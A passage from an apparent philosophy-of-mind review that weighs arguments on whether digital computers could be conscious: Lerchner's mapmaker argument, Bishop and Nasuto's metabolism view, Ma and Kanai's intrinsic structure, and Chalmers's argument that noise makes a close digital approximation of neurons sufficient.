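Searle would reject that demand, because he didn't think the computer was missing a kind of organization. But he left it to neurobiologists to discover which causal powers produce minds, and until we know that, we can't tell whether a computer could have those powers.

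### The abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to avoid relying on intuitions about strange systems. Alexander Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, though the paper presents his own views and not the company's. He argues that computation cannot produce a mind because there is no computation until a mind is there to interpret it. In outline:

(1) At the scale of brains and circuits, physical processes are continuous.

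(2) A computation consists of changes among a finite set of symbols.

(3) Physics alone never supplies such a set. Someone has to decide which physical states count as the same symbol.

(4) Only an agent with concepts can decide this, and only an agent with experiences can have concepts.

(5) So computation presupposes experience and cannot be what produces it.

Lerchner starts from the standard account of what it is for a physical system to carry out a computation. The system changes from a physical state p to another, p′, while the computation goes from an abstract state A to A′. The system implements the computation if there is a mapping f such that

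f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.

For example, if f maps 5 volts to "1" and 0 volts to "0", a wire that drops from 5 volts to 0 has gone from 1 to 0. The voltages are in the machine, but Lerchner thinks the abstract states (A) and the mapping (f) are concepts in the head of someone he calls the mapmaker. He gives the example of a clock whose hands pass through a continuous range of angles. The clock tells the time only because somebody takes one of those angles to mean three o'clock.

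He supports (4) with an account of how we form concepts. On this account, we acquire the concept of red by experiencing many red things and extracting what the experiences have in common. A computer program can also sort pictures by colour, but Lerchner thinks it finds only a dense region in its data, which is not a concept unless an experience of red underlies it. He concludes that computational functionalists have the order wrong. They think that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness. He thinks that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation.

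Lerchner also makes an argument about causes. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would switch in the same way whatever its symbols stood for. The same is true of a neuron, whose sodium channels open because the voltage across the membrane rises. Lerchner would say that pain in a brain is itself a physical process, so it has whatever effects that process has. A functionalist can say the same about a physical process in a computer. The argument shows at most that a symbol's meaning alone has no physical effects, which functionalists do not need to deny.

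Lerchner also argues that if running a program could make a chip conscious, the chip's capacity for consciousness would have to come from its material alone, whatever program it ran. This overlooks that loading a new program physically changes the chip, by altering the charges stored in its memory and so which voltages depend on which others. Two chips made of the same material can therefore go through very different physical processes when they run different programs.

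Premise (4) also depends on a demanding notion of a concept. If having a concept of red by definition requires experiencing red, then an unconscious machine has no concepts, but it might still sort, remember and infer. Lerchner and the functionalist disagree about whether those activities could constitute an experience, and a definition can't settle that.

### Thresholds with nobody watching

The obvious objection to (3) is that physical systems already sort continuous quantities into groups. Neurons were turning graded voltages into spikes long before there were people to describe them. Similarly, in one common family of logic chips, all inputs below 0.8 volts have one effect and all inputs above 2 volts have another.

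Lerchner anticipates this objection and answers it by distinguishing discretization from alphabetization. *Discretization* happens when a physical system settles into one of a few stable states, such as a transistor holding at 5 volts. He agrees that this needs no mapmaker. *Alphabetization* is the further step of assigning those states to a fixed set of symbols, which he thinks only a mapmaker can do. When a voltage rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, the machine changes physically but the computation doesn't, because the mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as the same.

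In the chip, however, the circuit itself removes some differences in voltage. Raising the input from 2.0 to 2.1 volts hardly changes the output, but raising it from 1.3 to 1.5 volts, around the switching point, can swing the output from one level to the other. Someone with a voltmeter who had never heard of logic would find the same thing. The designers chose the threshold, but once the chip is built, its behaviour no longer depends on them. Nothing in the chip labels the two levels "1" and "0" or interprets them.

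Lerchner's argument then depends on whether a computation needs such names. If it does, he is right that there are no computations without mapmakers. But functionalists could then give up the word "computation" and say that the mind depends on a system's causal organization, including its thresholds, and his argument would not apply to that view.

Lerchner's own account also seems to need thresholds. To avoid putting an interpreter inside the brain, he says that a living organism's metabolism divides its continuous surroundings into discrete states without anyone reading them. So he allows that the right kind of physical process can do the dividing on its own. He then has to explain why metabolism is the right kind and the switching of a transistor is not. That seems to require a theory of consciousness, but he claims that his argument does not need a complete one.

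### One device, two gates

The idea that computation depends on an interpreter is older than Lerchner's paper. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace it back through Searle to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory. Their clearest illustration, from a 2013 paper they co-authored, is an electronic device with two inputs and one output. The first three columns of this table describe the device completely.

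| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With 5 V as "true" | With 0 V as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If 5 volts means "true", the device's output is true only when both inputs are, so it is an AND gate. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same physical device is an OR gate. Bishop and Nasuto infer that what a system computes always depends partly on how an observer labels its states.

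The example proves that the voltages alone don't make the device an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but not that the device can be any gate you like. If you can label each of the three wires separately, there are eight ways to label the device, each giving a different logical function. In all eight functions, one row of the table has a different output from the other three, so the device has a structure that every labelling preserves. No labelling turns it into an "exclusive or" gate, whose output is true when exactly one input is true, because two rows of that gate's table have one output and two have the other.

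In some circuits, swapping "true" and "false" everywhere leaves even the function unchanged. A full adder, a circuit computers use for addition, takes three binary digits and gives their total in binary on two wires, one for twos and one for ones. Suppose the inputs are 5, 5 and 0 volts, and the outputs are 5 volts on the twos wire and 0 volts on the ones wire. With 5 volts as 1, the circuit has added 1, 1 and 0 to get 2, which is 10 in binary. With 0 volts as 1, it has added 0, 0 and 1 to get 1, which is 01. Both sums are right, as they are for every other combination of inputs. You could still spoil the addition by labelling the wires inconsistently. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that the number of possible readings shrinks as a system becomes more complex, but maintain that the labelling always plays a part.

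Lerchner gives a similar example in which one sequence of voltages could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Bishop and Nasuto describe a chess program that could equally well control a strip of coloured lamps in an art gallery. These cases show that a machine's workings don't fix what people use it for, or what they take its states to stand for. But the melody and the share prices can rise and fall in the same pattern. A functionalist can hold that this pattern fixes the mind without holding that it fixes whether the device is playing music.

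Putnam went much further in 1988, after giving up the functionalism he had helped to found. He argued that, with a suitable mapping, any ordinary object can be read as carrying out any computation for a limited time. Bishop's later "Dancing with Pixies" argument builds on this to conclude that if carrying out the right computation were enough for consciousness, rocks, clouds and rivers would be conscious.

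The mapping fails because it matches only what happened, as Block's vending machine shows. Suppose that a rock warms up in the sun and passes through three temperatures. Call the first and third "state 1" and the second "state 2", and call each bit of warming "a nickel". Under these labels, the rock has done what the machine does when someone puts in two nickels. But the machine table also specifies what would have happened if the first coin had been a dime, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Kanai and Ma therefore require an implementation to work for every input, not just for a single run that someone has matched to the table afterwards.

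### Structure without a mapmaker

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai (2026) accept the critics' point that labels imposed from outside can't make a system conscious, but they don't give up computational functionalism. They propose that if consciousness is computational, it depends on structure that belongs to the system itself and stays the same however anyone consistently relabels the system's states. Kanai's slogan for intrinsic computational functionalism, as Bishop and Nasuto quote it, is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." In the two-input device, the intrinsic structure would be the pattern common to the AND and OR readings.

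Ma and Kanai need a way to tell which structure a system has in itself, and in Kanai and Ma they propose interfering with the system. They describe a small machine with two registers, x and y, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. At each step the machine receives an input of 0 or 1 and outputs whatever x holds. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1, and otherwise 0.

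Now compare two other machines with the same outputs. One replaces the lasting registers with a long chain that has a new pair of components for each time step. The other looks up each output in a table. No test of inputs and outputs could tell the three machines apart, at least until the chain runs out. But holding register y at 0 in the original machine changes everything that register does from then on. To get the same effect in the chain, you would have to hold a different component at every step. The table has no part that works like y, unless someone builds one in. These differences are in the machines, and an experimenter could find them without deciding what any 0 or 1 means.

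Bishop and Nasuto agree that one voltage constrains another whether or not anyone is watching. But they object that "the right causal organization" is an abstract type, which different systems can share, so a mapmaker still has to decide which systems belong to it. This objection seems too broad. Storms are also a type, and two storms need not have a single molecule in common, but a storm can damage a roof without a mapmaker classifying it. Bishop and Nasuto's own view also relies on a type, since they hold that every instance of consciousness is identical to some physical process "of the relevant kind."

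Their other objection is that two systems could share a causal organization while only one is alive, and only the living one would have anything at stake. Ma and Kanai don't claim to rule this out. Their criteria specify what a computational account of consciousness would have to look like, but not which structures matter for experience or whether any such account is true.

### Metabolism as the alternative

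Bishop and Nasuto call their view metabolic physicalism. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself, including the machinery that does the rebuilding. Biologists call this self-production "autopoiesis". A computer, by contrast, depends on people to make and repair it. Bishop and Nasuto argue that self-production gives an organism a stake in what happens to it, so that hunger matters to an animal in a way that a low reading could never matter to a thermostat. They think consciousness depends on self-production.

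Bishop and Nasuto also think that no machine could become conscious by degrees. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen described organisms as "closed to efficient causation", which means roughly that the system as a whole produces every part that does the producing. Bishop and Nasuto cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that a system either has this property completely or lacks it. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't show that consciousness depends on the property. There is also some reason to doubt that the two are closely linked, since a person under general anaesthetic continues to metabolise but is usually not conscious. Metabolism could still be necessary for consciousness, but something else must explain why the person loses consciousness and later regains it, and changes in how the brain's parts affect one another are an obvious candidate.

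One of their examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that contracts when something touches it and contracts less often if the touching continues. This is habituation, a simple form of learning. Researchers have traced it to changes in the cell's receptors, and Bishop and Nasuto say that the chemistry is the learning, rather than merely carrying it out. A functionalist can agree about *Stentor* and still ask why the chemistry counts as learning. The natural answer is that it makes the cell respond less to repeated stimulation, which is a causal role. Bishop and Nasuto allow that other processes might play the same role in other organisms.

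They are closer to functionalism than their argument makes them appear. Like Searle and Lerchner, they allow that something non-biological could be conscious, and they extend their account to systems "functionally equivalent to metabolically active systems". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) lists the organism, along with behaviour and computation, among five levels of functional description. Someone could hold that a mind depends on a causal role that includes self-maintenance, and so be a functionalist in the broad sense, while denying that any pattern of information processing is enough. Simulating self-maintenance, like simulating a storm, does not produce the thing simulated, so a computer that simulates a cell repairing its membrane does not repair a membrane.

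### If neurons were perfectly binary

Graded voltages, diffusing chemicals and electric fields have played little part in these arguments. We can test whether the arguments depend on them by imagining an animal whose neurons have none of them. Each neuron is still a living cell in a living body, but in every millisecond it either fires or does not, and it affects other neurons only by firing.

Searle's argument would be the same if neural signals were graded. His man could leave the valves half open to imitate them, and Searle would still say that the pipes copy only the brain's formal pattern. The argument about AND and OR would also hold, and it is clearest with only two values. For example, McCulloch and Pitts's "and" neuron becomes an OR gate if we read silence as "true".

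Lerchner's argument does not depend on neurons being analogue, although it begins with the claim that physical processes are continuous. He says that digital, analogue and quantum computation all need a mapmaker, and that replacing digital chips with fully analogue ones would not remove that need. In a footnote, he adds that even if physics is discrete at the smallest scale, turning physical states into symbols would still take a mapmaker. The same reasoning would apply to a binary neuron, because he thinks physics cannot give states meanings, and having fewer states would not change that.

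Bishop and Nasuto would presumably have no trouble with the imaginary animal either, since it has a metabolism. They also discuss the opposite case, a robot controlled by a living network of rat neurons grown in a dish. The neurons had graded voltages and chemistry, but Bishop and Nasuto see no sign that the system understood anything, and they attribute this to the lack of a living body around the neurons. The experiment is weak evidence for metabolism in particular, because the network also lacked most of the organization of a rat's brain. But their explanation shows that they don't think analogue signalling is enough for understanding.

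Dreyfus is a partial exception. His claim that all-or-none pulses don't make a brain digital would still hold, since the firing rate might carry the information. But his complaint about solving an analogue device's equations applies only if the brain is an analogue device. If each spike in the imaginary animal were a separate step in the processing, a computer going through the same steps would be doing what the brain does, at least by Dreyfus's standard.

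Lerchner's paper also discusses real neurons, in response to Chalmers's argument that a person would stay conscious if silicon chips with the same inputs and outputs gradually replaced all of their neurons. Lerchner objects that a chip which copies only a neuron's electrical firing leaves out the neuron's part in the body's chemical and hormonal network. He compares the chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but does not release the hormones that a real heart does. But releasing hormones that affect the rest of the body is also one of the heart's functions, and a better artificial heart could do that too. Similarly, one could require a replacement neuron to release the right chemicals. Lerchner would still object that the replacement isn't alive, but that objection has nothing to do with how neurons signal.

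It therefore makes sense to treat the analogue objection separately. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) do this in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, which sorts fourteen objections to consciousness in digital machines. They place the claim that consciousness requires analogue processing among objections about what kind of algorithm a system runs, and point out that someone who believes it can still think that the mind is computational. They place the worry that anything can be read as computing anything among objections about physical implementation.

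Graded signals affect the functionalist's reply. Kanai and Ma require that the group a system's state belongs to, together with the input from outside, determine which group it will be in next. The groups "firing" and "silent" might well meet this condition in the imaginary animal, but they don't in real neurons. If two silent neurons are at −60 and −50 millivolts, and both have a threshold of −45, an input that raises each by 10 millivolts leaves the first silent at −50 and makes the second fire. So "silent" is too coarse a group, and a functionalist has to divide the voltage more finely. Random variation in the voltage complicates this further, because Kanai and Ma have worked out their mathematics only for systems with finitely many states, separate time steps and no randomness. They leave open how to extend it to a system like the brain.

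## The view that a close digital approximation is enough

If a functionalist account has to distinguish more levels of a neuron's voltage than "firing" and "silent", the number of levels matters. A digital computer can hold only a finite number of digits, so it could never match a brain whose workings depended on exact values. Many functionalists reply that no brain could depend on exact values, because random variation would obscure all but the first few digits. If so, a computer could approximate the voltage as closely as it needs to.

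### Turing and the differential analyser

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) contains an early version of this reply. According to the Brains Blog, he had implied in a 1947 lecture that brains are digital computing machines, but in 1948 he said they were probably "continuous controlling machines", though he added that they closely resemble many discrete ones. By 1950 he flatly denied that the nervous system is a discrete-state machine, one that jumps between separate, definite states.

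Turing considered the objection that perhaps we can't expect a discrete-state machine to mimic the nervous system, because a small error about the size of an impulse arriving at a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse that leaves it. Spikes don't vary in size in quite this way, but that doesn't defeat the objection, because a small error near the threshold can determine whether the neuron spikes at all.

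Turing's answer relies on his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. He replaced the person with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, such as how far a shaft has turned. If you ask it for the value of π, it gives an answer that is close but not exactly right. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly which answer the analyser would give, but Turing suggested that it could choose one at random, with probabilities like these:

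| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

These answers average about 3.141, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 0.009. Turing thought the interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

How closely the probabilities have to match depends on how long the interrogator keeps asking. Suppose the analyser answers 3.14 50% of the time and the computer does so 55% of the time. Over 100 questions, the computer would give that answer about five more times, a gap that chance alone often produces. Over 10,000 questions, the gap would be about 500, which is far too large to be chance. The order of the answers also matters. If the analyser tends to read high for an hour and then low for an hour, the interrogator will be able to detect a computer that makes a fresh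 random choice every time. The computer could imitate the drift too, but only if its programmer knew about it.

Even a perfect imitation would match only the answers. The computer could look up π and add a random error, with nothing inside it that corresponds to the turning shafts. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called it "a very strong one". He thought it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well. He also said that he did not mean to deny that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he did not think we have to solve it before we can answer his question. His argument therefore gives us reason to think that a digital machine could hold a conversation without revealing that it lacks continuity, but anyone who thinks that a mind depends on what happens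 inside the machine would need a stronger argument to be persuaded that it has one.

### Chalmers's argument from noise

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, argues that a digital simulation of the brain's own processes could have all of the brain's cognitive capacities. In outline:

(1) Biological systems contain noise, or random background variation.

(2) Noise washes out differences beyond a certain level of precision, so no process in the brain can depend on them.

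(3) A digital simulation can match the brain to that level of precision and further.

(4) So a digital simulation can do whatever the brain can reliably do.

Chalmers supposes, for illustration, that the noise is at the level of one part in 10^10, and proposes working to one part in 10^20 to be safe. This precision requires only 67 binary digits, because each extra digit halves the size of the steps.

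Chalmers claims that the simulation would do something the brain *might* have done if the noise had been slightly different. He doesn't claim that it would do exactly what the brain does on a given occasion, since a tiny rounding error can sometimes grow into a large difference. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, explains the idea using a band of possible outcomes. If you reach for the same cup many times, your hand might land anywhere within a centimetre of the handle. According to the argument, your duplicate's hand only has to land somewhere in that band.

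As well as landing in the band, the duplicate has to produce each outcome about as often as you do, as in Turing's table. If its hand always landed a full centimetre to the left, each reach would be one you might have made, but nobody who watched the whole series would mistake it for yours. In a note, Chalmers recommends simulating the noise as well, in case a pattern in the rounding pushes behaviour in one direction.

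He also describes what a brain could do if its precision were unlimited. Turing had proved that no digital computer can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A voltage with unlimited precision could encode the answers, with its first binary digit being 1 if the first program stops, its second being 1 if the second program stops, and so on. A system that could read this voltage perfectly could solve the halting problem. But noise of 1% would hide everything after the first six or seven digits. Continuity could therefore make a great difference in principle, but it is unlikely to do so in anything as noisy as a brain.

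Shores (2009) notes that Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg rely in part on the same argument when they argue for simulating human cognition digitally. Shores says this while introducing a defence of the argument by the philosopher Whit Schonbein.

The argument from noise supports a conclusion only about capacities. Chalmers classes the objection from continuity as "external", meaning that it denies that a computer could behave as we do. "Internal" objections grant the behaviour but deny that the computer would have a mind. He relies on a separate principle to get from the right capacities to experience, that any two systems with the same fine-grained organization have the same experiences. A critic could reject this principle and hold that differences in a neuron's voltage affect what a person feels, even when they are too small to affect anything else reliably. The person then couldn't reliably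 notice, remember or report the difference in feeling. The argument from noise doesn't rule this out, but it is hard to see what evidence could support it.

### How many digits a voltage needs

Suppose that the voltage at some point in a neuron ranges over 100 millivolts, contains no frequencies above 1,000 hertz, and has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 millivolts. To record it digitally, we have to *sample* it (measure it at regular intervals) and *quantize* it (round each measurement to one of a fixed set of values).

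If a signal contains no frequencies above B hertz, slightly more than 2B samples per second determine it completely, including its values between the samples. A fluctuation that the samples missed would have to contain frequencies above B. For a limit of 1,000 hertz, that means just over 2,000 samples per second, or about one every half-millisecond. If the voltage peaks between two samples, we can still calculate the time of the peak much more precisely than to the nearest half-millisecond. Real signals have no perfectly sharp upper limit, so engineers filter out the fastest changes and sample more often than the minimum.

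Quantizing loses some information, but the loss has to be compared with the noise. If we count voltages as different when they are at least 0.5 millivolts apart, a 100-millivolt range contains about 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 distinguishable levels, which take log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, to encode. Even this count is generous, because someone using a single reading to decide between two neighbouring levels would be right only about 69% of the time.

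Now suppose that we store each sample with 12 bits. That gives 4,096 steps of about 0.024 millivolts each. The typical rounding error is the size of a step divided by √12, or about 0.007 millivolts. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the total is

√(0.5² + 0.007²) ≈ 0.50005 millivolts.

Rounding has raised the noise by about 0.01%.

The formula used for fly photoreceptors, B × log₂(1 + S/N), also gives this voltage's channel capacity, which is the maximum rate at which it could carry information to another cell. If the voltage is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the signal's power is about 3,300 times that of the noise. The capacity is then 1,000 × log₂(3,301), or about 11,700 bits per second. Our recording uses 2,000 samples of 12 bits each second, or 24,000 bits per second, which is about twice the capacity.

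Averaging complicates premise (2) of Chalmers's argument. A difference of 0.1 millivolts cannot be reliably detected in one reading with 0.5 millivolts of noise. But if a cell could average 100 readings with independent noise, the noise in the average would be 0.05 millivolts, and the difference would start to become detectable. The noise floor, below which differences cannot reliably affect anything downstream, therefore depends on how long downstream cells can average their inputs and how many inputs they combine.

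Averaging repeated readings doesn't help the critic much. Each further binary digit takes four times as many readings, so ten more digits would take about a million times as many. Averaging the rounded digital readings also recovers differences smaller than a single rounding step, because the noise is much larger than the steps. If the true voltage lies a quarter of the way from one step to the next, the noise scatters the readings over many steps, and their average still comes out a quarter of the way along.

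### How noisy real neurons are

The 0.5 millivolts of noise was an assumption, and measurements from the eyes of flies suggest that real graded signals can be much noisier. At 2,000 samples per second, the 4,100 bits per second measured at housefly synapses is about two bits per sample. A compact disc stores about 700,000 bits per second for each of its two channels. The fly figures come from particular cells under particular lighting, but the true rate would have to be more than a hundred times higher to exceed the capacity of an ordinary digital recording.

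Chemical transmission also adds noise. In the earlier example of a connection with five release sites, each spike releases an average of 1.5 vesicles, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the effect of one spike varies by about two-thirds of its average size.

The lasting strength of a synapse might be much more precise than any single transmission across it. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated this precision from electron microscope images of the rat hippocampus. Many synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrites, and larger spines tend to have stronger synapses. Sometimes one axon contacts two spines on the same dendrite. Both synapses then connect the same two cells, so they have the same history. If experience sets the strength of a synapse precisely, the two spines should be about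 the same size.

When one axon contacted two spines on the same dendrite, the spines were almost identical in size. Spine volumes overall varied by a factor of 60, but the typical variation within such a pair was only about 8%, for small and large spines alike. When the two spines were on different dendrites, their sizes were no more alike than those of spines chosen at random. Bartol and colleagues calculated that the full range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, each about 17% larger than the last, which corresponds to 4.7 bits per synapse. They counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer would tell them apart correctly 69% of the time. With a standard of 76%, the number of sizes falls to 23.

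It is surprising that such unreliable synapses should match so well, and Bartol and colleagues suggest that each synapse averages its activity over time. If a spike releases transmitter with probability p, the number of spikes needed to bring the variation down to a fraction v of the average is

n = (1 − p) / (p × v²).

With p = 0.3 and v = 0.083, this takes about 340 spikes, or between five and six minutes of firing once a second. With p = 0.1, it takes about 1,300 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes. Averaging over many spikes can recover a signal below the noise floor, so we can't infer the precision of a stored quantity from the noise in a single event.

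The estimate of 26 levels is a minimum for a synapse's precision, though people sometimes cite it as the limit. Some of the variation within pairs may come from measurement error or from other differences between the spines, in which case the synapses are more precise than the estimate suggests. The argument from noise requires a maximum, which this estimate does not provide. The sample was also small, at fewer than 20 pairs, and spine size is only a proxy for synaptic strength.

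The uncertainty matters less than it might, because a digital system needs few extra bits to be much more precise. If synapses were a thousand times more precise than Bartol and colleagues could show, a simulation would need about ten more bits for each one, or about 15 in total. Other findings suggest that the number of bits needed varies between synapses and over time. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* cites evidence from another part of the hippocampus that long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, increases how much information they can store. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* explains that the number of receptors at a synapse fluctuates, which gradually degrades the stored information unless the cell uses energy to counteract it. Since precision takes energy,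 it would be odd if synapses were vastly more precise than they had to be, though this doesn't tell us how precise they have to be.

A simulation would also have to record where the synapses are. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that growing a new synapse in one place rather than another can store information. If an axon could connect to any of 1,000 cells, recording which one it connects to takes about 10 bits, roughly twice the 4.7 bits for the synapse's strength. But this information is discrete, so a digital system can store it without rounding.

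### When noise is useful

Noise hides small differences, but it can also help a neuron respond to weak inputs. Suppose that a neuron rests 4 millivolts below its threshold and that a weak input raises its voltage by 3 millivolts. Without noise, the neuron never fires, so the input has no effect on the rest of the brain. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 millivolts puts the voltage above the threshold about 2% of the time without the input and about 31% of the time with it.

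A simulation that left out the noise would get this neuron badly wrong, however many digits it used, but a simulation can include noise by adding a random number to the voltage at every step. The computer doesn't need a physical source of randomness. Turing noted that you can't normally tell by observing a machine whether it has a random element, because a machine without one could get a similar effect by basing its choices on the digits of π. Anyone who thinks true randomness matters can connect the computer to a device that supplies it.

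The random numbers need the right statistics. Suppose two neurons like the one above both receive the weak input, and a third cell fires only when they fire at the same moment. Both are above the threshold about 10% of the time if their noise is independent, but 31% of the time if they share the same noise. A programmer who knew how noisy each neuron was but not whether the noise was shared could be wrong about how often the third cell fires by a factor of three.

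A simulation's designers could also mistake a signal for noise. The photoreceptor experiments counted any variation between repeats as noise, but in the middle of a brain, much of that variation may come from other neurons involved in different tasks. Replacing it with random numbers would remove those neurons' signals. A simulation should therefore include those neurons and use random numbers only for events that are random for the brain's purposes, such as whether a particular vesicle is released.

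Noise can make up for some of the effects of rounding. Eliasmith (2002) cites the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's observation that digital models of chaotic systems tend to get stuck in a fixed or repeating pattern, and that adding noise reduces the problem.

Godfrey-Smith is not satisfied with this kind of reply. He calls the role of noise an important "micro-functional feature" of living systems, and adds that a neuron never responds to the same stimulus in the same way twice, because its own activity keeps changing it. He concludes that noise is another functional difference between brains and computers, and does not justify a looser standard of sameness. But a simulation can include both noise and rules that change with activity, so neither necessarily distinguishes brains from computers. His stronger argument is that comparing single operations isn't enough, because small differences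 can build up over time.

### Accurate numbers and accurate rules

The calculations about sampling and rounding show that a computer could *record* a neuron's voltage closely enough, but a simulation would also have to respond to new input. If we recorded every voltage in your brain for an hour and played the recording back, the numbers would be accurate but would not change in response to anything said to you. Turing recognised a similar difference. He thought a machine that just played a record of someone reading a sonnet would be "an easy contrivance", but a machine that could answer searching questions about its sonnet probably would not.

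A simulation calculates each new value from the previous ones, so it needs accurate rules as well as accurate numbers. Errors in the rules can be far larger than rounding errors. Shu and colleagues found that a raised voltage boosted the effect of spikes by 29%, and a simulation that ignored this would understate the effect of those spikes by more than a fifth. The rounding error with 12-bit numbers is thousands of times smaller, and adding more digits would not correct the mistake in the rules.

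Rounding can also cause errors in a running simulation that it doesn't cause in a recording. Suppose a simulation stores the strength of each synapse as one of the 26 levels, about 17% apart, and each learning event strengthens a real synapse by 1%. After 16 events the real synapse is about 17% stronger. In the simulation, rounding to the nearest level removes each 1% increase, so the synapse never changes. The gaps between levels therefore have to be small compared with the smallest change that matters, which may be much smaller than the smallest difference detectable in the synapse after learning.

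One solution is to use more digits. Another is to make the simulated synapse jump a whole level at random, about once in every 16 events, so that its average change is correct. Learning with coarse steps can work well in a large enough network. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses synapses that have only two possible strengths, and finds that when there are many of them, the best rule is to change a small, random fraction for each new pattern. But this differs from learning in which every synapse changes slightly, and a simulation that used it might match the brain's average performance without matching what happens at individual synapses.

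A more radical objection is that even perfect rules would leave out the brain's causal structure. *Algorithmic Causality* (2019), a blog post about Chalmers's theory of computation, argues that a numerical computation has an entirely different causal structure from the process it simulates. One neuron in a brain affects another directly across a synapse, whereas the processor in an ordinary computer fetches the number for the first neuron from memory, does some arithmetic and stores a new number for the second.

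Chalmers would point out that changing the first neuron's number would still change the second's in the way that the second neuron itself would have changed. But the influence takes a different route, which every other pair of neurons shares. Whether that matters depends on whether a mind requires only the right pattern of dependence or also a separate physical part for each part of the brain. This disagreement is serious, but it isn't about continuity, since it would arise in the same way for a computer that simulated a brain with perfectly binary neurons. A crowd in which each person stood for one patch of membrane would avoid the problem, even though their notes carried rounded numbers.

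### Digital parts in living people

Some people think that medical devices already show that a close digital approximation is enough. A cochlear implant uses a digital processor to turn sound into electrical pulses, which electrodes in the inner ear deliver to the auditory nerve. People who use one can hear, so it seems a digital part can replace a biological one without removing experience.

The example is stronger than it first appears, because the implant replaces cells that use graded signals. In a healthy ear, sound bends tiny hairs on the receptor cells, which respond with graded voltages and release transmitter onto the nerve. The implant bypasses these cells and makes the nerve fire directly. Many users can follow speech well, although music often sounds poor. This shortcoming is not good evidence for the analogue objection, because a more precise digital processor would not fix it.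 An implant has only about a dozen to two dozen electrodes in place of thousands of receptor cells, and the current from each electrode spreads to many nerve fibres.

A cochlear implant supplies the brain with input, as a phone does. During a digital call, a computer samples and quantizes the speaker's voice, but nobody concludes that the phone is part of what makes the listener conscious. Someone who thinks that experience depends on graded signals in the cortex would expect cochlear implants to work, because they leave the cortex as it was. The same goes for retinal implants. A robot arm that responds to brain signals receives the brain's output, and it too leaves most of the brain's own processing alone.

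These devices show that not every stage between the world and an experience has to be analogue. To test the more plausible claim that the brain's central processing has to be analogue, surgeons would need to replace some of the cells that do that processing. Block, whom Godfrey-Smith quotes, doubts that this would be easy even for a single neuron. A replacement might have to deal with transmitters that spread slowly through the surrounding fluid and with gap junctions that let many kinds of molecule pass between cells. He thinks such mechanisms may be difficult or impossible to simulate "in real time in a small space". Those limits apply to a part that has to work inside a living brain, but not to a computer simulating the whole brain, which could use as much time and space as it needed.

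## The view that the brain computes, but not digitally

Several philosophers and neuroscientists think the brain works very little like a digital computer, although a digital computer might be able to approximate it closely. They accept that the brain computes, a claim Searle and Lerchner reject as an account of the mind, but they reject McCulloch and Pitts's description of neurons as logic gates. Whether their view rules out digital minds depends on what they mean by "digital" and "analogue", and they don't all mean the same thing.

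### Von Neumann's mixed machine

John von Neumann, who had used McCulloch and Pitts's notation to describe a digital computer in 1945, compared computers with brains in *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958. He began by observing that the nervous system looks digital at first sight, because a nerve pulse either occurs or doesn't. But pulses can make a muscle contract or a gland release a chemical, and both vary in degree. Sense organs inside the body may then respond to the contraction or the chemical by setting off new pulses. A single process can therefore go from digital to analogue and back several times.

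Von Neumann also noticed that nerves often convey a quantity, such as a pressure, by the frequency of their pulses. This takes many more pulses than writing the quantity in digits would, but errors do less damage. Suppose a nerve signals the number 100 with 100 pulses in a second. If one pulse fails, the signal becomes 99, an error of 1%. In binary, 100 is 1100100, and losing the first 1 leaves 0100100, which is 36. However, von Neumann estimated that a frequency code was precise to only two or three decimal digits, compared with about ten for the computers of his day. Since small errors grow over a long calculation, he inferred that the brain must get its results in fewer steps, by methods unlike those of ordinary arithmetic.

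His mixed picture has held up well. Voltages in a neuron's dendrites are graded, spikes are all-or-none, and the amount of transmitter each spike releases varies. *Primary cilia and neural computation* defines neural computation as combining graded inputs, turning them into discrete outputs at a threshold, and routing those outputs onwards. It is less clear how to classify a series of spikes whose frequency carries the message.

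### Spikes that are not digits

In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that a typical series of spikes is neither digital nor analogue, and that neural computation is therefore its own kind of computation. They rely on three notions of computation.

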